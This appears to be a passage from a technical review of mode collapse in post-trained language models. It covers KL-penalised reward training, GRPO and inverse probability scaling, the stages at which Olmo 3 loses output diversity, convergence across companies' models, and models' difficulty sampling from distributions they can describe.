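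Zhang and colleagues also checked four other preference datasets with five base models. The preferred reply was the more typical one in about 52% to 62% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. This is weaker evidence about people, because GPT-4 labelled one of the datasets and the comparison did not control for correctness. Even in HelpSteer, clear writing may be both more predictable and more helpful, so some of the measured bias could reflect real quality.

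The estimates of α also need rescaling before they go into the formula for γ, because Zhang and colleagues fitted them to the average log probability per token, while the formula uses the log probability of the whole reply. For two replies of 100 tokens each, a fitted α of 0.57 becomes 0.0057 in the formula. γ is then 1.06 at β = 0.1, which would barely change a 60/40 split, but 6.7 at β = 0.001, which would turn it into 94/6. The data therefore support the direction of the effect, but its size depends heavily on the penalty and the length of the replies. As a remedy, Zhang and colleagues propose a prompt that asks for several answers with probabilities.

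### One peak or two

Researchers often explain mode collapse by the direction of the KL divergence, whose value depends on the order of the two distributions. Let p be the target distribution and q the distribution fitted to it. Reverse KL, KL(q ‖ p), is large when q gives substantial probability to something that is very unlikely under p. Forward KL, KL(p ‖ q), is large when q gives almost no probability to something that is likely under p.

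The difference is easiest to see when q can have only one peak and p has two. Suppose the evidence supports a drug dose near either 20 mg or 80 mg, with equal weight on each and a standard deviation of 10 mg around each peak. The best bell curve by reverse KL covers only one peak, because covering both would put probability on the doses between them. This is called mode-seeking. The best bell curve by forward KL is called mass-covering because it reaches both peaks. It is centered at 50 mg, with a standard deviation of about 32 mg, so its most likely dose is a blend that the evidence hardly supports. It puts 25% of its probability between 40 and 60 mg, where p has only 2%.

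The penalty in reward training is a reverse KL divergence. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) argues that this is why models settle on one answer, and proposes a method that approximates forward KL instead. *The Choice of Divergence* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) likewise argues that choosing a different divergence is a neglected way to keep a model's answers diverse.

GX-Chen and colleagues object that the picture of one curve and two peaks doesn't carry over to language models. A bell curve can't match both peaks because it has only one, but a language model can put probability on two separate answers. In their simulations, a flexible distribution reproduced both peaks under either divergence. The rearranged objective above shows that penalized reward training minimizes KL(π ‖ π*), so if π* has two peaks, a model that reaches the optimum will have both. To explain the collapse, we therefore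 need to look at π*, which depends on the reward, the reference model, and the kind and strength of the penalty.

They identify two common ways for π* to end up with one peak. When β is small, a slight difference in reward becomes an enormous difference in probability. When two answers receive the same reward, as correct answers usually do in RLVR, the exponential factors cancel and the answers keep the ratio they had in the reference model. A ratio of 99 to 1 therefore stays 99 to 1 at every value of β, however weak the penalty.

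When the rewards differ, β determines which answer leads. In one of GX-Chen and colleagues' simulations, the better of two good answers earned 1 instead of 0.75 but was about 6.7 times less likely under the reference model. The two should be equally likely when

β = (1 − 0.75) / ln 6.7 ≈ 0.13

The simulated model did switch its preference between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10.

A forward KL penalty changes the target but doesn't guarantee two peaks either. GX-Chen and colleagues show that the optimum becomes β π_ref(y) / (Λ − r(y)), where Λ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. In the rater example, with an evenly split reference model, the result is 89/11 at β = 0.1, compared with 98/2 for reverse KL. At β = 0.01 it is 99/1, while reverse KL gives the minority answer essentially no probability. The choice of divergence therefore affects how quickly the second answer disappears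 as β falls. It doesn't help when the rewards are equal, because the answers again keep their reference ratio.

GX-Chen and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-3B to output either 1 or 2, with the same reward for both. All but one of these runs ended up giving only one number, usually 1, which the base model already favored. When the researchers raised the reward for the rarer number just enough to make both equally likely at the optimum, many runs learned to give each about half the time.

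The target distribution only partly explains this result. With equal rewards, π* keeps the base model's ratio of 1s to 2s, so a run that starts with some of each should end with some of each. The target also never reverses the base model's preference between equally rewarded answers, so it can't explain a run that settles on 2. Something in the course of training must also shift probability toward one of the tied answers.

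### How equally good answers drift apart

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, find such a push in the average reward itself. They analyze a simplified model that chooses directly among outcomes, with a softmax over one logit per outcome and no penalty. As training follows the gradient of the average reward, the log odds between outcomes i and j change at the rate

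p_i a_i − p_j a_j

where p_i is the current probability of outcome i, and a_i is its advantage, meaning its reward minus the current average. The probabilities appear here because a model receives feedback on an outcome only as often as it chooses it. If two outcomes have the same positive advantage, the one that the model already chooses more often gains more.

For example, suppose answers A and B each earn a reward of 1 and C earns 0, with starting probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. The average reward is 0.8, so A and B both have an advantage of 0.2. The log odds of A against B grow at a rate of 0.2 × (0.5 − 0.3) = 0.04, even though both answers earn the same reward. By the time C has fallen to 1%, A's probability is 78% and B's is 21%. If training continued forever, A would approach 100%.

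Answers with equal rewards drift apart under this objective only if there is a worse outcome to improve on, or if chance in the sampling disturbs the balance. If A and B are the only outcomes and both always earn 1, their advantages are zero and the formula predicts no change. When there is a worse outcome, the drift slows as that outcome disappears. Sinha and colleagues' conclusion that collapse is inevitable, even among outcomes with equal rewards, is therefore too strong as a general claim. A KL penalty changes the objective, and at the new optimum tied answers return to their reference ratio, though a small β makes the pull towards that ratio weak.

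In practice, however, worse outcomes are common. In the experiment with 1 and 2, the model also had to learn the required format, so early in training it had badly formatted replies to improve on. This may partly explain why the more common number took over.

The remedy that Sinha and colleagues propose is inverse probability scaling, which divides the reward for each outcome by its current probability. In practice, the program estimates that probability from a group of replies to the same question. If 12 of 16 replies give A and 4 give B, and both are correct, each A earns 1/0.75 = 1.33 and each B earns 1/0.25 = 4. The total is 16 for either answer, so A no longer benefits from being more common. In the simplified model, the logit of outcome i then changes at the rate

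r_i − p_i Σ r_k

which is zero when p_i equals the outcome's share of the total reward. Outcomes with equal rewards end up with equal probabilities.

They tested the method on HypoSpace, a set of puzzles that each have several valid solutions, all of which a program can list. They trained Gemma-3 4B and measured the share of valid solutions that appeared in its samples.

| Task | GRPO | GRPO with inverse probability scaling |
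|---|---|---|
| Causal graphs that fit experimental data | 16.0% | 43.9% |
| Block structures that fit a view from above | 31.6% | 90.0% |
| Logical expressions that fit observations | 9.5% | 60.7% |

These large gains depend on the settings. On the causal task, the share ranged from 17.6% with groups of four replies to 43.9%, the figure in the table, at the best of 15 settings. Small groups give poor estimates of an outcome's probability, while in large groups a rare outcome can receive an extreme reward. To limit such rewards, the program raises any probability below a chosen minimum to that minimum.

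The method also increased the number of different high-scoring molecules that a chemical model found, from 5,695 to 7,371 on one task. On a second task, the model found 1,478 with this method and 1 with the standard method. The second result is weaker evidence for the method than it appears, because GX-Chen and colleagues obtained more than 5,400 molecules using the same standard method with a larger budget on a task of the same name.

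Sinha and colleagues ran a smaller experiment that bears more directly on answers with several wordings. They built a grid with two equally rewarded destinations, one reachable by 35 paths and the other by 7. A model trained with GRPO reached both early in training but ended up going almost exclusively to the one with 35 paths. With inverse probability scaling, the model kept visiting both at similar rates, though it still used only a few of the paths to each. A diagnosis that a model can reach through many lines of reasoning might have the same advantage over one with few. To correct for this in open-ended text, a program would first have to group replies by diagnosis.

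For the patients whose descriptions look alike, the scaled reward also makes the probabilities in the simplified model settle at 60/40 instead of 100/0, because appendicitis and kidney stone earn average rewards of 0.6 and 0.4. Repeated sampling would then reveal the split, but only 52% of the replies would be correct.

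## How much variety post-training removes, and at which stage

The formulas for reward training describe its target distribution, but most assistants go through several kinds of training. To find out which stages reduce variety, researchers compare checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved after each stage.

### The first reports

People noticed the loss of variety before they knew which kind of training caused it. Conjecture's *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), by the pseudonymous researcher janus, compared OpenAI's base model davinci with text-davinci-002, a version trained to follow instructions. The base model gave varied replies to "Are bugs real?", while the instruction-trained model almost always replied that there is no one answer to this question, often with more than 99% probability on each token. A noncommittal reply can therefore be the single answer left after training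 removes the others, so it doesn't show that the model was ambivalent.

Raising the temperature did not restore the lost variety. At 1.4 the replies hardly changed, and at 1.9 they became nonsensical rather than usefully different, because a high temperature makes senseless tokens more likely along with sensible alternatives. When janus rewrote the middle of a reply, the model often returned to the same closing sentence word for word.

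The post blamed RLHF at first, but janus later added a correction because several credible sources reported that text-davinci-002 had not been trained with RLHF. OpenAI had instead fine-tuned it on highly rated samples. *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* then reported that the collapse was stronger in this model than in models trained with RLHF, and that some RLHF models had higher entropy than base models.

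The effect of RLHF on variety also depends on the task. Kirk and colleagues found in 2024 that RLHF made summaries less varied but had no meaningful effect on variety in instruction following, according to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026).

### Three training routes from one base model

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) gives the most detailed comparison of stages. It covers 13 checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3: the base model, three from the Think line, three from the Instruct line, and six RL-Zero models. The Think and Instruct lines both go through supervised fine-tuning, DPO and RLVR, while the RL-Zero models go straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. Each checkpoint generated 16 replies to every prompt in 15 tasks, including summaries, code,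 mathematics, stories and contested questions.

Their main measure of variety uses a separate model to turn each reply into a vector that represents its meaning, then averages the cosine distance between pairs of replies. A score of 0 means the replies are all alike. The table shows how much each stage changed this score, as a percentage of the base model's score.

| Route | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Share of base variety kept |
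|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | not used | not used | −7 | 93% |

The Instruct row shows a model trained from the fine-tuned Think checkpoint rather than from the base model, so its own supervised fine-tuning started at 38% of the base level of variety and raised it to 62%. DPO then lowered it again. Further training can evidently restore some of the variety that earlier training removed.

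Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference between the lines to their data. Think learned from about 2.3 million worked examples written by only two models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, while the Instruct examples came from more sources and left out the reasoning. Their explanation is plausible, since supervised fine-tuning teaches a model to reproduce the spread of its examples. But the two datasets differ in several ways, and the researchers did not test the effect of the number of sources separately.

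The RL-Zero models kept 93% of the base model's variety despite having no KL penalty, which seems to conflict with the theory of reward training. But that figure averages over many tasks that the training never rewarded. The models also changed less in other ways, solving 50% to 61% of the grade-school mathematics problems in GSM8K, compared with 93% for Think and 80% for Instruct. On code tasks, the version rewarded for working code kept 90% of the base variety, while one trained with general rewards kept all of it.

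The Vendi score, an effective number of dissimilar replies, fell from about 3.4 in the base model to 1.8 in the finished Think and Instruct models, but a measure of varied vocabulary stayed level or rose. For stories in the Think line, the vocabulary measure rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while the distance in meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. The finished models told similar stories in more varied words. Another language model, acting as a judge, still preferred those stories to the base model's in more than 97% of comparisons.

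All these figures come from sampling at a temperature of 0.6 with a nucleus cutoff of 0.95. If two answers were split 90/10 at a single token, these settings together would remove the less likely one. The measurements therefore can't be used to tell whether an answer has vanished or only become fairly unlikely.

The Think models reason in writing before they answer, which might narrow their answers. To test this, the researchers inserted an empty reasoning block so that the models answered at once. The answers became no more varied on nearly all tasks, though stories became slightly more varied. Accuracy fell by 18% on GSM8K and by 32% on geometry problems. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the narrowing is in the network's weights and that changes at the time of use alone can't fix it. The test supports the first conclusion better than the second, because a user can also change the prompt.

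The preferences that appear at supervised fine-tuning may already exist in the base model. In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) trained the base model Llama-3.1-8B on 980 examples, 30 of which were metaphors on unrelated topics. The trained model already had a favorite image for most of the topics they tested. Adding one example that used the favorite image raised that image's share of the model's metaphors to between 48% and 92%, depending on the topic. Adding "Time is a sandwich" had no such effect, and 48% of the model's metaphors for time still involved a river. Fortier and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning can reveal and amplify a preference but not introduce one. However, in their follow-up, five to seven copies of an implausible metaphor were enough to teach it, which weakens the claim that fine-tuning cannot introduce a preference.

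### Lost errors and lost alternatives

Some of a base model's variety consists of mistakes. Karouzos and colleagues therefore measured variety both among all 16 replies and among only the correct ones, on six tasks with checkable answers. For example, if variety fell by 0.20 among all replies and by 0.12 among correct replies, they would count 60% of the loss as real narrowing and the rest as the removal of errors.

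| Task | Share of the loss that remains among correct replies |
|---|---|
| Following format instructions | 83% |
| Mathematics | 57–64% |
| Short Python programs (MBPP) | 38% |
| Python functions (HumanEval) | under 10% |

Most of the real narrowing in this table is not a loss of ambivalence, because correct replies to a mathematics problem all reach the same answer and can differ only in method and wording.

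Variety can fall mainly because the model makes fewer errors. About half of the base model's replies to GSM8K were correct, and taking its most common answer out of 16 raised its accuracy by 24%. The same procedure raised Think's accuracy by only 0.4%, because its replies were nearly always correct and nearly always the same. This loss of variety is desirable because it came from learning to solve the problems.

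But the same calculation can be misleading when a patient's symptoms fit two diagnoses equally well. If the patient turns out to have appendicitis, every reply that names a kidney stone counts as an error. A model that stops giving this reply would seem to have improved, but it will be wrong about the next patient with the same symptoms who has a stone. The calculation properly separates errors from alternatives only when the question contains enough information to determine the answer.

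A narrow distribution can also be concentrated on the wrong answer. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the most common of 16 replies was less accurate than a single reply at temperature zero for every model tested.

### Contested questions

The Think line lost the most variety on TruthfulQA (79%) and PRISM (78%). PRISM contains prompts about values and controversial subjects, so a lost alternative there might be a view that many people hold.

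Karouzos and colleagues also used a classifier that judges whether one reply contradicts another. On PRISM, the finished Think model scored above the level they treat as net contradiction, and the Instruct model scored below it. Think's replies were therefore close in meaning by the first measure but contradictory by this one. The researchers say they cannot tell whether the model was expressing several stances or was merely incoherent.

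Either could produce these scores. Suppose the question is whether a city should ban cars from its center. If half the replies support the ban and half oppose it in nearly the same words, their vectors may be close together even though the model is fully ambivalent. But the replies could also all support the ban and contradict each other about whether it would increase traffic elsewhere. To tell these cases apart, someone would have to label the stance of each reply, count the labels, and check that each reply takes the same stance throughout.

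The 78% also doesn't measure how many views disappeared. As with semantic entropy, a model that gave the same balanced account of both sides every time would score as collapsed, while one that defended the ban with 16 unrelated arguments would score as varied, even though it never presented the other side. Karouzos and colleagues acknowledge this limit and call for tests for particular perspectives instead of statistical spread.

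### Erased, or absent by default

A model that never expresses a view unprompted may still be able to express it on request. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, tested the two separately. They used questions about everyday decisions, each with two reasonable options that express opposite ends of a cultural value, such as individualism and collectivism. For each of six values, they trained one copy of a model toward each end. They used supervised fine-tuning on GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4, and also tried DPO on GPT-4.1 mini and RLHF on Llama-3.1.

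After a small fraction of one pass through the supervised fine-tuning data, the models chose the trained side by default on nearly all new questions. As training continued, they also lost the ability to answer from the opposite side when explicitly instructed to. When they failed, they gave the trained answer whichever side the instruction named.

The models might have failed to follow the instruction because they were refusing, or because they could no longer tell which option it called for. To distinguish these explanations, Dierking and colleagues asked them which option expressed the opposite value. On the questions where the models had failed to follow the instruction, they usually got this wrong too, so refusal explains only a small share of the failures.

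The researchers then trained the final Llama models briefly on recognition questions of this kind, with no examples of steering, where the model follows a requested value. Recognition and steering both rose from near zero to over 90% on new questions, and the models mostly kept their trained default. The two tasks are worded similarly, so the recovery may partly reflect transfer between prompts. Even so, its speed suggests that the earlier training had left much of the relevant knowledge in place. Some models that no longer chose the opposing option could still argue for it in their own words, at least until training went further.

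In this experiment, a user could not reliably get the opposing answer by asking, but a developer could restore it with a little training, so it had not been erased. Deployed assistants may lose less variety, because their training doesn't push every answer toward one side of one value.

Creative writing shows a milder loss of variety. *Language Models are Lazy Poets* (2026) examined about 1.1 million poems from 16 open-weight models. The models often repeated themselves, but with enough samples they also produced novel poems, without any special prompt or change to the models. The paper calls this laziness rather than collapse.

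Neither kind of recovery amounts to ambivalence. A reader who asks ten times will almost certainly miss an answer that appears once in 10,000 replies. A model that can argue for collectivism on request but otherwise always recommends the individualist option has a default answer distribution of 100/0.

### Correct solutions under verifiable rewards

Measures based on meaning vectors leave room for doubt about whether two replies really differ. d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, avoid the problem with tasks that have several correct solutions, where a program identifies the solution that each reply reached. In one task, the model colors the points of a graph under given rules, and each valid coloring counts as a separate solution. Their measure is

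1 − Σ q_c²

where q_c is the share of correct replies that reach solution c. This is the probability that two correct replies, drawn at random, give different solutions. It is 0.5 for an even split between two solutions and 0 if every correct reply is the same, and it doesn't rise just because a model is right more often.

Training Qwen2.5-3B on five kinds of task with three RLVR algorithms reduced the measure of variety in 14 of the 15 combinations. The number of Python problems that the model solved in more than one way fell from 73 of 128 to as few as 22. This fits the theory that if one of several equally good answers has an early lead, that lead grows during reward training.

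The researchers also tested seven models from 2026, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.3 and Kimi K3. Their averages ranged from 0.142 for Claude Opus 5 to 0.320 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Those values match two-way splits of about 92/8 and 80/20, although many of the problems have far more than two solutions. On the hardest graph problems in this comparison, all 1,024 replies from GPT-5.6 Sol were correct, and 95% of pairs gave the same coloring. If the replies had been spread evenly over the valid colorings, about 19% of pairs would have matched.

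Drawing more samples helped little. With 512 replies per problem, GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 1.7 colorings on the hardest graph problems and 1.3 solutions on Python problems that had about 355. Prompt wording mattered in some cases. Removing guidance about the method from algebra prompts led both GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 Sol to produce more distinct solutions.

The researchers had no earlier checkpoints of these commercial models to compare, so the results don't show which stage of training caused the concentration. The tasks also have many equally acceptable answers, so a user who sees only one valid coloring loses a choice but is not misled about what is true.

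### When a model is too varied

A model can have less variety than its base model and still have enough. Skobelev and colleagues instead compare a model with the population it should represent, using the probability that two independent answers match. If people split 60/40 on a question, two randomly chosen people agree with probability 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52. If a model splits 95/5, two of its answers match with probability 0.905, which is 1.74 times as high. A ratio above 1 means the model has too little variety, and a ratio below 1 means it has too much.

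Four instruction-tuned models answered three large opinion surveys, each responding as a member of a given demographic group. Three of the models had typical ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, and the fourth had a ratio close to 1. On programming problems, where the ratio compares the structure of the models' programs with that of human solutions, two Gemma models were too uniform and two Qwen models were too varied. Those ratios ranged from 0.74 to 1.64.

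Further supervised fine-tuning on human answers moved the models toward the human level, whether they started above or below it. With more than about 3,000 survey examples, every typical ratio was within 10% of 1. Small amounts of data could move a model further from the human level. The model that started closest to it reached a ratio of 2.22 on one survey before it recovered.

Their mathematics shows why the error can go either way. Suppose the true split is 60/40, and separate training runs produce 70/30 half the time and 50/50 the other half. The average split is right, but the probability that two answers from the same run match is 0.54 instead of 0.52, so random error alone makes models look too uniform. A consistent error can make them look too varied. If the true split is 80/20 and every run produces 60/40, the probability is 0.52 instead of 0.68. Supervised fine-tuning therefore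 has no built-in tendency toward collapse, which fits the evidence from Olmo 3 that the training examples matter.

A ratio of 1 does not guarantee the right answers, though. If people favor a policy 60 to 40 and a model opposes it 60 to 40, the ratio is still 1.

### The same answer from different companies

If one model leaves out an alternative, asking another company's model may not reveal it. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 50 replies from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests, then compared vectors representing the replies' meaning. In 79% of cases, a single model's replies to one request had an average similarity above 0.8, where 1 means identical. Average similarity between different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. When asked for a metaphor about time, most models compared it to a river.

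*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) reexamined these results. Jiang and colleagues had compared their scores with those of replies to unrelated requests, which have a similarity of only about 0.1. Schaeffer and colleagues instead used replies that expressed different ideas in answer to the same request, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs had a typical similarity of about 0.7, and 20% to 32% of them exceeded 0.8. Replies in the original data exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some convergence remains, but much of the high similarity comes from answering the same request. There was also no comparison with human replies, and people have compared time to a river since antiquity.

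Schaeffer and colleagues also found that asking for unusual metaphors reduced the most common idea's share of the replies they could classify from 48% to about 35%. The effective number of ideas didn't change significantly.

In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) avoids meaning vectors by asking models for a single word. Parikh gave 96 prompts, such as "Name a tree", to 105 models, including releases as recent as GPT-6.1 and Claude Sonnet 5.5. "Oak" made up 95% of the answers about trees, and "serendipity" made up 46% of the answers when the prompt was just to pick a word. The models' answers were more concentrated than people's in 18 of the 20 categories with human data. Word frequency does not explain the models' concentration, because sampling in proportion to it would have given the leading answer an average share of 12% instead of 63%. In three open training pipelines, supervised fine-tuning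 moved the models further toward the shared answers than any other stage did.

Several companies' models moved toward the common answers over successive releases, but Anthropic's latest generation partly reversed the trend.

None of these tests involves answers that contradict each other. A model that names an oak isn't denying that a maple is a tree. Similarly, *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (2026) found lighthouses in half of 20,000 generated stories, but a story without a lighthouse doesn't contradict a story with one. Models could share all these habits and still disagree about a diagnosis, or write very different stories and all make the same confident mistake.

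D'Aliberti and colleagues ran the closest test of whether a second model helps, combining four replies from each of two models. All 21 pairs found more distinct solutions than the average of their two models with eight replies each, but the gain was only 0.12 to 0.27 solutions per problem.

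## Describing a distribution and drawing from it

Sometimes people want a model's replies to vary in known proportions. Researchers who use language models in place of survey respondents, for example, treat each reply as one draw from the views of a group. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, tested whether models can make such draws. In each of 200 separate calls at a temperature of 1, they told GPT-4o to answer A with 70% probability and B with 30% probability. All 200 replies were A, and when they swapped the percentages, all 200 were B.

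The instruction therefore affected which answer the model gave, but not how often the model gave it. Another target put half the probability on 1 and half on 5. GPT-4o never gave 2, 3 or 4, as instructed, but it also never gave 5.

For a 70/30 split, A's logit should be ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, higher than B's. The gap was 6.5 without any percentages in the prompt, and adding the instruction widened it to 14.75, which leaves B with a probability of about 1 in 2.5 million. Temperature divides the logits, so shrinking that gap to 0.85 would take a temperature of about 17, which would also make nonsensical tokens almost as likely as A and B. At OpenAI's maximum temperature of 2, B would appear about once in 1,600 replies.

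Jang and colleagues then tried seven changes to the prompt on five target distributions, such as warning the model about its bias or giving it examples. The average total variation distance from the target was 0.52 with the plain prompt and between 0.43 and 0.52 with the changes. A model that always gave the most likely answer would score 0.54 on these targets. But when the prompt asked for a list of 20 draws, or for the probabilities themselves, the average distance was 0.03.

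One of the unsuccessful prompts told the model to draw its answer by thinking of a random number between 0 and 1 and answering A if the number was below 0.7. GPT-4o applied this rule correctly every time, but its numbers were all between 0.23 and 0.65, so it always answered A. It also favored certain numbers when asked simply for a random whole number from 1 to 100. It gave 42 in 78% of calls, and when the prompt ruled out 42, it gave 37 in 52%.

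### Sampling before and after post-training

Base models come closer to the targets. The table shows the average distance over five targets for three pairs of models.

| Model | Base | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.20 | 0.54 |

Instruction tuning doesn't make every target harder to match. On the 70/30 target, the tuned Llama model missed by 0.02, while its base model missed by 0.15.

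OLMo-2, an open model with a published checkpoint for each stage, got worse throughout post-training. Its average distance was 0.236 for the base model, 0.321 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.411 after DPO and 0.442 after RLVR. Each stage starts from the previous one, so these figures don't show what DPO or RLVR would do alone. Supervised fine-tuning and DPO increased the distance by about the same amount, whereas in the Think line of Olmo 3, supervised fine-tuning accounted for nearly all the lost variety.

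The comparison between base and tuned models has a weakness, because the base models saw three worked examples before each request and the tuned models saw none. Jang and colleagues therefore ran a second test that kept the prompt the same and added varying amounts of the change from tuning to the base model's parameters. For Qwen2.5, the average distance rose from 0.198 with none of the change to 0.459 with all of it, and to 0.519 with 125% of it. So the prompt explains only a small part of the gap. Further training in general is not the cause, since a version of Qwen2.5 with extensive further pretraining, mainly for code, did slightly better than the base model, with a distance of 0.168.

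Other experiments found a change in the same direction. In *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026), the instruction-tuned model chose numbers less uniformly than its base model in all 15 usable pairs. Gu, De and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, asked models for a random digit and looked directly at the probabilities. Olmo 3 Think gave the digit 3 a probability of 69%, while its base model gave every digit between 6% and 14%.

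### What an accurate description shows

Jang and colleagues describe their result as a split between what a model knows and what it does. This reading is generous for the artificial targets, because the prompt specified the distribution, and a model can describe a target such as "70% A and 30% B" by copying the two numbers.

A distance of 0.03 is what we should expect from copying. When the model replied with probabilities, a program made 200 draws from them and compared the draws with the target. Because the draws were random, the average distance would have been about 0.04 even if the model had copied every number exactly.

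To write a list of 20 draws, the model has to turn percentages into counts, which takes a little more than copying but doesn't involve drawing. Jang and colleagues collected ten lists for each target and found that the items came in almost the same order every time. For a fair coin, the model tended to alternate heads and tails. When they asked for a list with only one item, the collapse returned.

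The survey experiment is better evidence of knowledge, because the prompt did not contain the answer. It used 100 questions from OpinionQA, a dataset built from Pew Research Center surveys of Americans, with answers on a five-point scale. In the usual method, GPT-4o answered each question as 100 different personas, each with a stated race, sex, age, education, income and party. The average distance between the pooled answers and the real survey results was 0.46. When GPT-4o instead described the whole population's distribution in a single response, without personas, the average distance was 0.22. Matching the personas to the people who had answered each question did not improve the usual method, whose average distance was then 0.48. Three smaller open models also did better with a single description.

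Part of the problem with personas is that their answers hardly vary. In a smaller test with 50 calls for each combination of persona and question, 57% of combinations produced the same answer every time. That consistency would be normal for one real respondent, but a persona with six attributes stands for many people, who disagree with each other. When Jang and colleagues varied the wording and the option order from call to call, the answers varied more and the average distance fell from 0.46 to 0.36.

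*BehaviorBench* (2026) reports a similar advantage on nine tasks that compare models with human behavior. Distributions that a model described in one reply tended to be more accurate than those pooled from repeated simulated answers.

A distance of 0.22 is still a large error, equivalent to describing a 60/40 split as 82/18. The model is also describing the public's opinions. Pew publishes its findings, so a model may have read these results or similar ones in training, and we couldn't infer from that whether the model itself is torn. It could correctly report that Americans are split 60/40 on a policy and yet favor the same side in every reply. For Qwen3-8B, the average distance between the pooled persona answers and the model's own description of the public was 0.51, so a fairly accurate description of people can still be a poor guide to what the model will answer.

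*Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) found a similar gap for flights from Indianapolis. When asked to name one destination, Llama-3.3-70B varied its answer very little, and its choices were far from the probabilities it listed when asked for a distribution. The paper interprets the single choice as the model's best guess and the list as its beliefs. But the two prompts also ask for different things, since someone who asks for one destination probably wants a good suggestion, not a random one.

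### A coin flip with outside help

A fairer test of knowledge would require the model to use a probability, not just repeat it. Xiao, Zenn and colleagues (2025) did this in *Flipping Against All Odds*, using simulated coins that landed on 1 or 0. They used a program to generate 100 flips from each of 11 coins, whose probability of landing on 1 ranged from 0% to 100%. They then showed Llama-3.1-70B the flips and asked whether they came from a coin with a given probability. The model was good at rejecting the wrong coins, but its accuracy fell sharply when it judged flips it had generated itself, because it had produced too many 1s.

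The model had to connect a probability with data, which it couldn't do by copying alone. But it could pass by counting the 1s, so the test shows only that the model has learned what flips from a 70% coin should look like, not that it represents a 70/30 split internally.

Xiao and colleagues also measured the error for 101 different probabilities, with 100 flips each. Llama's average error was 25 percentage points when the prompt gave only the probability of a 1, and 12 points with the best wording, which gave the probabilities of both outcomes. The best wording differed between models. Having the models reason before answering didn't reliably reduce the error.

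Their remedy is verbalized rejection sampling, which adapts a standard statistical method. Suppose the target is 70% 1s and 30% 0s. The procedure has four steps:

1. A program flips a fair coin.
2. A prompt gives the model the target probabilities, the fair coin's probabilities and the result of the flip.
3. The model decides whether to accept or reject the result.
4. If the model rejects it, the program flips again, until the model accepts one.

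For a result x, the correct probability of acceptance is

A(x) = P(x) / (M · Q(x))

where P is the target, Q is the fair coin and M is the largest value of P(x)/Q(x). Here M is 0.7/0.5 = 1.4. The model should therefore accept every 1, since 0.7/(1.4 × 0.5) = 1, and accept 43% of 0s, since 0.3/(1.4 × 0.5) = 0.43. Accepted 1s then make up 50% of all flips and accepted 0s make up 21%, which is a 70/30 split.

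The method still relies on the model to make a random choice, which models do badly. It helps because the program supplies some of the randomness. The model simply accepts every 1 and only has to choose at random when the flip is a 0. If it accepts 33% of 0s instead of 43%, the final split is 75/25, so an error of 10 points in the decision becomes an error of 5 points in the result. But the method fails if the model always makes the same decision about 0s, producing 100/0 if it rejects them all and 50/50 if it accepts them all.

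Across four ways of wording the target, the method reduced Llama's average error from 20 percentage points to 6. Most errors for the other three models also fell by more than half. Some of the improvement comes from the prompt itself. When Xiao and colleagues used the same prompt but always proposed a 1, so that the program supplied no randomness, the average error was 12 points. It is unclear why the prompt helps. The model usually wrongly left M out of the acceptance probability, and instructions to include it made the results slightly worse.

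### Newer models and random-number tools

Newer models have similar difficulty. In *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, Zhao, Du and Wang (2026) asked 11 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, to draw from 15 distributions, with 1,000 separate calls for each. Ten of the 11 models failed a statistical test on every distribution. The test is strict, since with 1,000 draws it would reject even a 65/35 split when the target is 70/30. But seven of the models missed the 70/30 target by about 0.3, roughly the error from giving the likelier answer every time.

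Jang and colleagues found larger differences between models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave 47 in all 200 calls for a number from 1 to 100, while GPT-5.4 gave its most common answer, 73, in only 11%. When asked for a 70/30 split, GPT-5.4 produced 77/23. Its average distance from five targets was 0.29, compared with 0.47 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.52 for GPT-4o. It is therefore too strong to say that GPT-5.4 cannot sample, though it missed one target by 0.50.

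Reasoning before the answer doesn't solve the problem. Gu and colleagues tested Qwen3 and Gemini models that reason at length, and found that the models understood the target distribution but still favored certain values. In one experiment, they told three Gemini 3 models to guard four servers by inspecting one at a time, each with equal probability. If the models had done so, an attacker would succeed 75% of the time. But they left one server almost uninspected, so an attacker who learned their habits would succeed at least 96.6% of the time.

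The same models can't reliably generate a random number, but they can use one to draw from a distribution if someone else supplies it. Gu and colleagues gave Qwen3-32B the number 0.639 and asked it to choose among seven colors. The model divided the range from 0 to 1 into seven equal parts, placed 0.639 in the fifth, and chose the fifth color. Over many such numbers, Qwen3 models with at least 4 billion parameters chose evenly among ten digits, and those with at least 8 billion could also draw from a bell curve.

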